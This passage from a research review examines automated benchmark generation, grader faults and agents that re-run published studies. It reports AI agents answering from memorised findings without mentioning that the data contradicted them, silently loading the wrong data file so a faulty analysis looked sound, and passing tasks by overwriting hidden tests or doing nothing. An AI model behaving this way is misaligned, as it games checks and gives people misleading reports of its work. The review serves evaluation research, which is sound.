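| Clinical imaging | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 |
| Clinical imaging | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.90 |

The generated biology tests match the ranking from the human-made biology test no better than the other tests do, and the closest match comes from a test of medical images. As with YourBench and MMLU, the agreement seems to reflect general ability. Some of the scores on the human-made test come from a public leaderboard and were obtained with different reasoning settings, which probably lowered all six correlations.

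In materials science, the rho between the human and generated tests was 0.59 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 0.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. These low figures are weak evidence against AutoSciBench, because all ten models scored between 92.7% and 97.7% on the human benchmark and that benchmark's ranking could easily be noise.

A clearer problem is that each generator does relatively badly on the test it wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 4.8 by 15 points on Opus 4.8's tasks, averaged over the three fields, but loses by 3 on its own. This happens because AutoSciBench keeps revising tasks until the model that wrote them fails them. The translation tests by Xu and colleagues had the opposite result, with each model ranking itself first.

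The same selection can exaggerate progress. Kim and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on tasks that Opus 4.8 generated, and that GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.1 points on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol generated. They present these leads as a sign of how fast newer models catch up with a fixed benchmark. But on tasks that the other company's model generated, the leads are only 6.6 and 3.3 points. Much of the apparent progress probably comes from choosing tasks that the older model had failed.

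### Broken tasks, hard tasks and human advice

An agent that gets credit for writing hard tasks can succeed by writing impossible ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that a broken task or a faulty grader can produce the same low score as a genuinely hard task. They therefore built several checks into AutoBenchmark, a pipeline in which an agent writes tests for AI agents that do research.

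In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks, proposed or accepted for a new version of Terminal-Bench, that no model had solved without cheating. For 78 of them, the reference solution worked and there was no sign of a technical fault or a way to cheat. Only 25 of those 78 had more than one successful run of the reference solution. For another 14 tasks the reference solution failed, for eight most failures were technical, and four could be passed only by exploiting the grader. The remaining 21 had too little evidence to judge.

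AutoBenchmark also makes the agent write a reference solution, and runs it through the real grader before any model attempts the task. If the solution scores below 0.9 out of 1, the agent has to repair the task. This check would have exposed GPT-5.4's ungraded questions in EvalBuilder, where a perfect answer scored 0.1. It can't catch every error, because the same agent writes both the solution and the grader, and may misunderstand the problem in both.

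An LLM judge then reviews the benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and gives an overall verdict. It found one benchmark whose files gave away the answers, and another that cited a statistics chapter but contained only a saved copy of a university's home page. In the run without human help, the main solver scored 100 on each of the first three versions, so the scores didn't reveal that the first version failed all five criteria and the third only two.

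Li and colleagues also varied how much a person helped. At the lowest level, the agent chose everything itself. At the next, a person described the aim in one sentence. At the third, the person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, and at the highest also gave advice during the run. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 did the building, judging and some of the solving. The table shows scores from two models that gave the agent no feedback, with lower scores meaning a harder benchmark:

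| Benchmark | Human involvement | Nemotron 30B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98 |
| Judging authors' replies to reviewers | One sentence | 81 | 83 |
| Judging authors' replies to reviewers | Detailed specification | 39 | 66 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have failed | One sentence | 75 | 91 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have failed | Detailed specification | 52 | 84 |
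| Repairing faulty training code | Detailed specification | 84 | not reported |
| Repairing faulty training code | Detailed specification and advice during the run | 49 | not reported |

A one-sentence instruction made little difference for Nemotron, while a detailed specification made the first two human-directed benchmarks much harder. The specification wasn't enough for the third, where the score fell only after a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, including one to test how the repaired code behaved instead of using a fixed checker.

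Opus 5's lead over Nemotron was larger on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that those benchmarks weren't simply broken, since tasks that nobody could solve would have narrowed the gap. On the task about replies to reviewers, Opus 5 led by 2 points with the one-sentence version and by 27 with the detailed one. On the task about failed ideas, its lead grew from 15 points to 32.

However, each benchmark has only ten tasks. In the run without human help, the agent chose its own subject, so that run's scores aren't directly comparable with the others. The study also doesn't compare any of the benchmarks with a human-made one to check whether they rank models correctly. It is good evidence that specific advice helps this agent write harder tasks, but much weaker evidence that those tasks measure research ability.

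### Which models design better tests?

The strongest available model may not write the best tests. In AutoSciBench, Opus 4.8 wrote harder tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol is generally the better solver. Zhu and colleagues suggest that skill at building benchmarks is closely related to skill at coding and research, but they ran each agent only once per reference, so their results are too noisy to show this.

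In *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues had six models write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts. They measured the share of questions they had to discard as faulty or ungradable, and how well the remaining questions separated strong models from weak ones. The second measure, called discrimination, is the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the rest of the test.

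| Question writer | Average discrimination | Discarded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Across six models, the rank correlation between answering questions well and writing good ones was 0.37. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designing tests is a separate skill. That may be true, but with so few models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the data are consistent with either a moderate relationship or none.

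They also found that models that had more questions discarded wrote questions that discriminated less (Pearson correlation −0.62), and suggest that ambiguity made many questions look hard. This result depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest questions discarded and wrote the most discriminating ones. Among the other five models, the correlation is about −0.15.

The model that wrote the best questions also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but wrote the most discriminating questions in Chinese computer science, where Zheng and colleagues discarded only 5% of its questions. Llama 4 Maverick, second overall, came last in that subject, with 24% discarded. How closely the new questions preserved the existing ranking of models also varied widely by subject. A company that chose its question writer by overall rank could therefore choose poorly for its own field.

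Human checks helped only a little in determining which questions were good. Two people reviewed 146 questions, and five had a fatal flaw according to at least one reviewer. But the reviewers' agreement on whether the answer keys were correct was close to zero after correcting for chance.

### Using a pipeline where the answer is unknown

Developers can check a pipeline only on cases where they already know the answer, but users want it for cases where nobody does. A company that already has every model's SWE-bench score needs EvalBuilder only for the next model, or for a kind of work that has no benchmark yet. A successful check supports these uses only if the pipeline works about as well on new cases as on the cases where it was checked.

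New models are often stronger than those used in the check, and prediction tends to fail for stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks. The methods performed markedly worse when the new models were stronger than those used for fitting, and few then beat a simple average. The paper concluded that the methods fail when they are most needed, for new models of unknown ability.

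*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same problem. When researchers fitted methods to the weaker models and tested them on the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a new model is easier to predict when the data include recently released models or one with very similar results. Testing on randomly held-out models can therefore overstate how well a method will predict the next release. Holding out the newest and strongest models would be a more realistic test.

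New subjects are harder because they may have no human benchmark. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they wanted to test coding agents on Meta's private code. Their agent (unrelated to BenchMaker) selects past code changes as tasks and revises the selection until four Claude models rank roughly as their release order and public results suggest. An LLM grader compares each solution with the change engineers made.

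Since the agent had fitted the benchmarks to that order, Shahidi and colleagues tested them on comparisons it had never used. Across five benchmarks and new tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5% (p = 0.004). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort (p = 0.002). They had predicted in advance which side of each comparison would score higher. This is much better evidence than the match to the original order, although both results were easy to guess, and GPT-5.5 was also the grader in the comparison it won.

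They also built graders that they knew were bad. One read only the coding agent's description of its work, not the code. It still correctly ordered all five pairs of Claude models that should differ. The pipeline rejected this grader only because it passed at least 90% of every model's solutions, above the allowed maximum of 85%. With a stricter pass mark, the pipeline could have accepted it. A grader that doesn't examine the code can therefore produce a correct ranking, probably because better coding models also write more convincing reports.

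Checking individual grades can catch such a grader without a reference ranking. On 142 tasks, the real grader accepted the engineers' own change every time and never accepted an empty change or one meant for another task. But it also accepted 8% to 28% of changes that included only the first half of the files. In a separate review of 30 tasks, engineers rated six as poor. They also judged five of the grader's 58 verdicts wrong. In all five, the grader had failed a solution for missing details that the task description never mentioned.

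## Written conclusions: agents that re-run published studies and report on them

Most checks so far have compared scores or rankings. But people who commission an evaluation usually read its written conclusions, and these can be wrong even when every score is right. For example, a report written by Bloom's judge described flattery as a fundamental trait of one model when a hidden instruction had caused it.

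Developers of benchmark pipelines have seldom tested the claims in their reports, so the best evidence comes from studies in which AI agents redo published research and people compare the results with the originals. The agents can often redo the calculations but are less reliable at drawing conclusions. Some of their correct conclusions may come from the model's training data rather than the repeated analysis.

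### One-Eval: from a request to a report

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in March 2026, that automates almost every step from a user's question to a written report. In one example, a user wants to test a model's general knowledge and some light reasoning. The system chooses MMLU, two other question-answering benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. It then downloads the data, works out which fields hold the questions and answers, picks the metrics, runs the model and writes a report. The report covers the model's overall profile, the likely causes of its failures and individual examples.

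The developers tested One-Eval on 100 requests without correcting it by hand. It found at least one candidate benchmark for 99 of them. For 85 it also got the settings right, and for 84 it went on to recommend metrics. The test stopped before any model answered a question, so the 84% figure shows only that a plan was ready to run, not that the benchmarks suited the request. The paper's other evidence is a worked example and a feature comparison with other tools, so the developers did not test whether the reports' claims were true.

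Some of One-Eval's rules could lead to a misleading report even if the scores are correct. It has prepared settings for popular benchmarks, but a language model chooses the settings for others. If a benchmark covers many subjects, One-Eval instructs the language model to pick one representative subject, or the first in the list if it can't decide. The instructions use MMLU as an example, where this would mean testing one subject out of 57. A report that called the result "general knowledge" would be wrong. When One-Eval can't run tests on code that a model has written, it can measure how closely the text resembles a reference solution, which is a poor basis for claiming that the code works.

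### Rebuilding the numbers

Before writing a conclusion, an agent has to get the numbers right, and Kohler and colleagues tested this step with their 48 social-science papers. A language model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its results tables, and the agents wrote their own code to fill in the missing numbers. People had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the published results.

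The seven combinations of model and scaffold got the sign right for 78% to 91% of the coefficients they produced, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The agents' scores exclude the coefficients they failed to produce, about 18% on average. For the best agents, the average result was within about 20% of the published value in over 60% of tables.

The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 got 91% of the signs right with the OpenCode scaffold, at $7.54 per paper, and 78% with mini-SWE-agent, at $1.11 per paper. Kohler and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the agent doing more work with OpenCode, such as reading more files and running more code.

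Failures most often occurred because the paper's description of its methods was incomplete or didn't match the original code. One paper, for example, didn't explain which number stood for Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause, followed by missing data and errors in extracting the methods. Language models identified these causes, so the breakdown is also an automated conclusion and may contain errors. It is plausible, though, and an unpublished detail could likewise keep a pipeline from matching a reference study.

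Repeated runs gave similar results for whole tables but not for single numbers. Two agents redid 20 of the papers to get three runs of each. Each table was graded from A to E for closeness to the published values, and for over 80% of tables the runs were at most one grade apart. But about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs by the same agent. A written claim that depends on one exact figure is therefore much less reliable than one about the general pattern.

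### ReplicatorBench: good interpretation scores and wrong verdicts

Kohler and colleagues used only papers with reproducible results, so their study can't show whether an agent would notice a claim that fails. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) also includes claims that failed. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human researchers had already tested on new data. In 20 cases the results met criteria set in advance, and in 19 they didn't, so an agent that always endorsed the published claim would be right only 51% of the time.

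The agent extracts details of the original study and searches the web for new data. It then designs the replication, runs the analysis, interprets the output and decides whether the claim met the criteria. In the table, the rows with percentages compare the agents' answers directly with those of the human researchers. The other rows show scores out of 100 from an LLM judge, GPT-4o.

| Stage | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
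|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of the study | 63.7 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 62.9 |
| Finding all the data needed | 15.8% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Designing the replication | 79.4 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 69.2 |
| Running the analysis | 95.1 | 95.2 | 80.5 | 69.1 |
| Interpreting the output | 91.3 | 94.5 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| Reaching the human verdict | 76.9% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 48.7% |

The agents were by far the weakest at finding data. Even the best agents found everything they needed for only 3 of the 19 studies with data online. This didn't affect the later stages, because the researchers then supplied the right data. The agents also had the human researchers' code. When GPT-5 had to write its own code, its verdicts agreed less well with the human ones. Its 77% success rate is therefore for an easier task than replicating a study from scratch.

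An agent could score high for interpretation and still often get the verdict wrong. GPT-5 mini scored 87 for interpretation but reached the human verdict on only 19 of the 39 claims, one fewer than if it had always endorsed the original study. The interpretation score is an average over 13 items, such as a summary of the run and a comparison of the statistics, so a wrong verdict may lower it only slightly. Similarly, a benchmark report could get a good average rating from a judge even if the one sentence that readers act on is wrong.

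With only 39 claims, small differences between the agents could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's verdicts runs from about 62% to 87%, which includes o3's result. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Some wrong verdicts came from analyses that appeared to have worked. In one case, an agent translated code from the statistical language R into Python, but the program crashed because the agent hadn't loaded the data. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file called "data_clean", although the original code used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the program ran without an error and gave the wrong result. Someone reading only the final report would have had no reason to suspect this.

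The judge's scores are also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues had three people and two models score 128 items from the design, execution and interpretation stages. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human scores and GPT-5's had 0.53, but the two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with each other. The people agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. But the choice of judge changed the results a lot. With GPT-5 as the judge, o3's interpretation score fell from 94.5 to 72.1, and GPT-5 took first place from o3. The verdicts are better evidence because comparing them doesn't require an LLM judge.

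### Checking each claim in a conclusion

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scored written conclusions in more detail. It gave agents the research questions and datasets from 30 published studies of how language models behave, but withheld the methods and findings. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

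A language model split each agent's conclusion and the published findings into single claims and matched them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published findings, and recall is the share of the published findings that the agent recovered. The overall score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent makes four claims, three of which are correct, and recovers three of six published findings. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6, or 60 on a scale of 100.

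The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 46.7. The tests date from August 2025, so the score is a poor guide to current models. On one task, Claude Code's scores varied widely between runs. It averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect conclusions and one completely wrong one would give.

The agents made most of their errors when planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer when writing or running the code. One published study tested whether models treat patients differently by race. Its researchers removed every sign of race from medical notes, then added a single racial label and compared the models' predictions. When the agents re-ran the study, they added labels without first removing the other clues, so they couldn't tell whether the labels or the other clues had caused a difference in predictions.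 Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this problem, because the arithmetic could be correct even though the experiment didn't answer the question.

Wang and colleagues' method counts a true claim as an error if the original study didn't report it. This seems to have been uncommon, since only 5% to 11% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question.

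### What experts found in complete manuscripts

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested systems that write whole research papers. They summarised eight award-winning machine-learning papers and adapted the summaries as input for six systems, which produced 45 manuscripts. Eight manuscripts were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37, and only those 10 received reviews from human experts, three per manuscript.

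The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Their average ratings for each system fell between borderline reject and reject. The 59% can't be applied to all 45 manuscripts because the experts saw only those that had passed the automated review. The experts also knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Most of the systems used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current systems could do considerably better.

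Human and automated overall ratings had a correlation of 0.29 across 10 papers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so this is very weak evidence on how well the two agree. Leaving out the rejected papers probably lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of quality. Agreement was much higher on soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84).

CycleResearcher writes papers without running any experiments, so any new experimental result in them must be invented. Yet it had the lowest rate of reported fabrication, at 33%, compared with 59% for Agent Laboratory, which does run experiments. Experts who read only a manuscript may be unable to recognise invented results that are well written. To check a report's claims, they would also need the code and logs.

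Gaddipati and colleagues did not score whether the manuscripts reached the original papers' conclusions. Such a score would have meant little, because the summaries included the papers' key findings and a system could have repeated them.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model that was trained on a study may recall its findings even when the instructions leave them out. It may then choose analyses that lead to the published conclusion, stop checking for errors once it reaches that conclusion, or write that conclusion whatever the data show.

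Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 60% of published questions and reports them regardless of its analysis. For the other 40%, its analysis is right half the time. It will match 80% of the published conclusions (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but it will be right only 50% of the time on questions that nobody has answered. The reproduction check would overstate its reliability on those new questions.

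Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested how much agents that analyse biological data need the data to answer correctly. They used 18 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies. Agents running three Claude models, including the recent Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, a difference of only 12 percentage points.

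They then altered the data, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or changing it to support a different one. In one test they deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies a type of cell, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, and the benchmark marked this as fully correct. When the evidence supported a different answer, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs.

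Zhang and Li counted an answer as based on the evidence only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or reported a problem when the key evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Only 41% of runs met all three conditions. This probably understates how much the agents used the data, because an agent without the key evidence could still reach the same answer by using the remaining data to rule out the other options. About one in five correct answers fitted that pattern, and a similar share looked like pure recall.

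Most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with it. An agent might have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-known biology. In a written report, though, omitting the conflict is a more serious fault than keeping the old answer, since a reader would assume that the data supported the conclusion.

Hiding the gene names gave the best evidence that prior knowledge was responsible. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, but had often answered from prior knowledge instead.

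LLM judges made the problem worse. In almost nine cases out of ten, a judge using the original answer key scored an agent that ignored reversed evidence higher than one that followed it. This is partly a result of the design, since nobody told the judges that the data had changed. But a reproduction check that treats the published conclusion as correct would likewise penalise a pipeline for following new evidence that contradicts that conclusion. When Zhang and Li told the judges to grade how well the answer followed from the data, the judges usually gave the higher score to the agent that had followed the evidence.

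### Controls for prior knowledge

The simplest control is to hide the published results. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents could see the results and often copied them. The final version kept the paper and its code from the agents and searched their programs for hard-coded results. This prevents copying, but it can't stop a model from recalling results it saw in training.

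Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, withheld the findings of three recent machine-learning papers and turned off web access. In their system, Station, several agents do research and share their results. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings. Codex, a simpler system running GPT-5.5, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14% to 21% depending on its model. Station included the models these simpler systems used, so if the models had remembered the findings, the simpler systems should have recovered more of them. This is fairly good evidence that Station's result came mostly from research, although its longer discussions might have brought out more of what the models already knew.

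A stronger control for memory is to use conclusions published after the model's training ended. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before that date with five from after it. Results were slightly better on the newer papers, but the difference was not significant. Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern either. GPT-5's average F1 on questions of medium difficulty fell from 44.5 for older papers to 23.1 for newer ones, but on hard questions it rose from 22.6 to 31.0. Each of these groups had five to seven papers, too few to rule out either memory or chance.

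Du and Chung also ran Station on two questions without choosing a paper to match, and some of its findings resembled those in papers published after the models' training. That is encouraging, but the researchers picked out interesting findings afterwards, so it doesn't show how often Station's conclusions are right. A model can also guess some findings published after its training, such as that a larger model will beat a smaller one.

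Running the model without the data shows how much it could have guessed. Zhang and Li did this, and *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a study of English intensifiers (words such as "very"). An agent that could search a large collection of texts produced findings that the same model did not predict without the texts. But four of the agent's five hypotheses drew on the kind of knowledge an expert would have, and only one came from the data.

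Researchers can also suggest a false conclusion and see whether the agent accepts it. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) tests six agent set-ups with no hint, a true hint and a false hint. Each set-up had only one run per condition, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a hint from chance. The 19 failed claims in ReplicatorBench allow a similar test on a larger scale, because the agents read the original paper and its conclusion before testing it. Reporting the error rate for these claims separately would show how often an agent wrongly accepted the paper's conclusion.

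Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should look for ways their own claims could fail. They say a convincing explanation or one significant result is not verification, because the analyses that would have disproved the claim may never have been run.

Developers could test benchmark reports much as Zhang and Li tested biology answers. They could swap the names of two models in a table of scores before a language model writes the report. If the report is still favorable to the model with the better reputation, its conclusion didn't come from the scores. Replacing the names with codes throughout the evaluation would also keep a model's reputation from influencing the choice of tests and the grading.

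## When the published conclusion rests on a faulty benchmark

In Zhang and Li's biology tests, LLM judges marked agents down for following evidence that contradicted the answer key. A reproduction check uses the human-designed study as its answer key, so it can mark down a whole pipeline for following evidence that contradicts that study.

Faults in published benchmarks are common enough to matter in practice. The best evidence from a repaired benchmark suggests that fixing them changes scores a lot but changes the overall ranking of models much less.

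### An agent that did nothing and scored 38%

τ-bench tests whether AI agents can serve the customers of an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings or orders, all within the company's rules. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses.

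The grader compares the final database with the one a correct agent would leave. When the correct response is to refuse, the database should not change, so any agent that leaves it alone can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025; a different team from EvalBuilder's) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

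The three-point lead means little, since the airline part has only 50 tasks. The larger problem is that nobody can interpret the GPT-4o agent's 35%, because different results could produce it. The agent might have passed 92% of the impossible tasks and none of the others, which would make it useless to an airline, or it might have passed half of the impossible tasks and 26% of the others, which would make it somewhat useful.

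Zhu and colleagues also developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of 43 checks based partly on a study of 17 popular benchmarks. Its two main requirements are that agents can solve a task if and only if they have the ability being tested (task validity), and that the grader passes them if and only if they solved it (outcome validity). The remaining checks cover reporting, including whether developers compare their results with suitable baselines.

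They applied the checklist to ten agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. OSWorld, a test of using a computer, underestimated agents because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points. Daniel Kang writes in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that the LLM judge in WebArena, a test of using websites, made simple mistakes, such as treating 45 + 8 as equal to 63.

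The team repaired one benchmark themselves, CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to hack websites. It had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. Fixing this and other faults removed a 33-point overestimate.

There seems to be no published correction of τ-bench's airline grading. A successor, τ²-bench, has a new set of telecom tasks, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (a different team from FIRE-Bench's) found no major issues in its 114 tasks and minor ones in five in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). This is encouraging for the successor, but it doesn't show that anyone changed how the airline tasks grade an agent that does nothing.

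### How a copied fault passes the check

Suppose a benchmark has 60 possible tasks and 40 impossible ones. Agent A solves 24 of the possible tasks. It correctly refuses 10 of the impossible ones but makes a forbidden change in the other 30. Agent B solves 6 possible tasks and gives up on everything else without checking any rules. A third agent does nothing.

The original grader passes an impossible task if the database is unchanged. A stricter grader also requires the agent to have looked up the rule and explained the refusal. The scores out of 100 are:

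| Agent | Original grader | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 34 |
| B | 46 | 6 |
| Does nothing | 40 | 0 |

A pipeline could write new tasks in the same proportions and copy the original grading rule. The agents would then score about 34, 46 and 40 points, which matches the published ranking exactly. A pipeline with the stricter rule would have a rho of −0.5 and a mean absolute error of 27 points, so it would fail the reproduction check even though it is better than the first pipeline, which would pass.

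The developers of the better pipeline might then relax their grading rule until the ranking matched. EvalBuilder's agents revise a benchmark to fit a reference ranking, and a similar agent could relax the rule without anyone noticing.

The ranking changes here because the agents differ in how readily they act. If they all left the same number of impossible tasks alone without checking, the original grader would give each the same number of extra points and the ranking would not change. Adding the do-nothing agent to the check would expose the fault either way, because its correct score is zero whatever the published study found.

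### How common the faults are

Inspecting benchmarks by hand takes experts a long time, so in 2026 several groups had language models do it. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions, files and grading code for each task. The model had to judge whether competent developers who saw only the instructions could reliably produce an answer that passed the tests. An issue counted as major if expertise could not make up for missing information, or if the tests checked the wrong thing.

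*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) used scanners running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine records of agents attempting benchmark tasks. The scanners searched for four faults: answers agents could find without doing the work, broken tools, tasks that were easy to solve by guessing, and unclear answer formats.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment.

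| Method | Benchmarks | What it found | How often people confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by Claude Opus 4.7 | 168 | Major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks | 73% of 56 major issues, or 91% with partial matches |
| Transcript scanners | 8 | Issues in five of the benchmarks | About 17% to 61% of GPT-5.4's flags, depending on the fault |
| BenchGuard | 2 | 12 defects in one, and 20 of 24 known issues in the other | The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12 |

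The 25.7% is an average over very different benchmarks. The share of tasks with major issues was 13% in mathematics and 42% in safety. It was 4% for SWE-bench Verified and 27% for the audited part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model flagged 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, which could mean that one fault affects the whole benchmark or that the model misinterpreted it.

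If 73% of the flags were right everywhere, the share of tasks with major issues would be about 19%. But the reviewers sampled from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the flags could be less accurate elsewhere. The audit also misses faults. A version that could read agents' attempts found 14 of the 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently decided to fix.

One confirmed fault was in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. A question shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence. A pipeline that wrote the same question with the right answer would be correct but would not match the reference.

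The transcript scanners were much less accurate, with F1 scores against human labels ranging from 0.14 to 0.74. The published figures imply that reviewers confirmed about 61% of GPT-5.4's flags for guessable tasks but only 17% of its flags for broken tools. They also imply that roughly a fifth of the transcripts checked for guessing had a clear problem, compared with 3% to 6% of those checked for broken tools. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts while grading, which may have raised their agreement with the scanners.

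Many false alarms arose because the scanners lacked information about what a benchmark's developers intended. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves out some software packages, and the scanners flagged this as a fault. They also found a real problem in a CORE-Bench task that required the agent to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the resulting plot. The label was already in the plotting code, and GPT-5.4 read it there without running the programs.

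Transcript scanners can't detect faults in grading code that the transcript doesn't show. Mohl and colleagues listed no confirmed faults in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, but this is only weak evidence that the grading there is sound.

The 12 defects BenchGuard reported were in ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. One task required agents to list molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for drug names. Agents that followed the instructions would fail.

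The 12 out of 12 covers only defects that the developers had confirmed, so it doesn't show that every flag was right. When Wang and colleagues compared the findings of a single-model version of BenchGuard with known faults in BIXBench, a biology benchmark, 39% of the findings matched a known fault exactly and 68% matched at least partly. The other 32% could be false alarms or faults that the experts had missed.

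A fourth project, COBA, also looks for mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules. The summary of *AgentSuite*, the platform that includes COBA, reports that it agrees closely with expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change an evaluation's outcome. The summary gives no figures for either claim, so it adds little to the estimates above.

### Does repairing a benchmark change the ranking?

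Wang and colleagues recalculated some public leaderboards after dropping the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out tasks with major or minor issues did not change the ranks of the top three systems, but one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight.

These changes in rank reflect small differences in score. The system that rose went from 74.8% to 88.0%, and the one that fell went from 76.8% to 87.5%. By then, less than one point separated fourth place from fifteenth, so a small change in score could move a system many places.

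Removing a task also doesn't show how models would do if someone repaired it. This audit had access to agents' attempts and test results, so it might have flagged tasks partly because agents failed them, and removing those tasks would raise scores. Wang and colleagues found that the audit also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

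Buchanan, Linderman and Re provide better evidence in *Benchmarks as Software* because they repaired the tasks. They found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released the corrected version as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which EvalBuilder later used as a reference. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation (rho) between the old and new rankings was 0.958, which corresponds to an agent typically moving one or two places.

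A pipeline that matched the corrected ranking perfectly would therefore still have a rho of 0.958 with the faulty one. Comparing overall rankings would barely reveal that almost a third of the reference's tasks had defects, while comparing absolute scores could make the same pipeline look wrong by up to 12 points for some agents.

Small changes in rank can still matter to someone choosing between the leading systems. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted patches that didn't fix the problem, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark in its own evaluations, giving unreliable grading as one reason. EvalBuilder and PACE both used SWE-bench Verified as a reference.

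### What benchmark papers leave out

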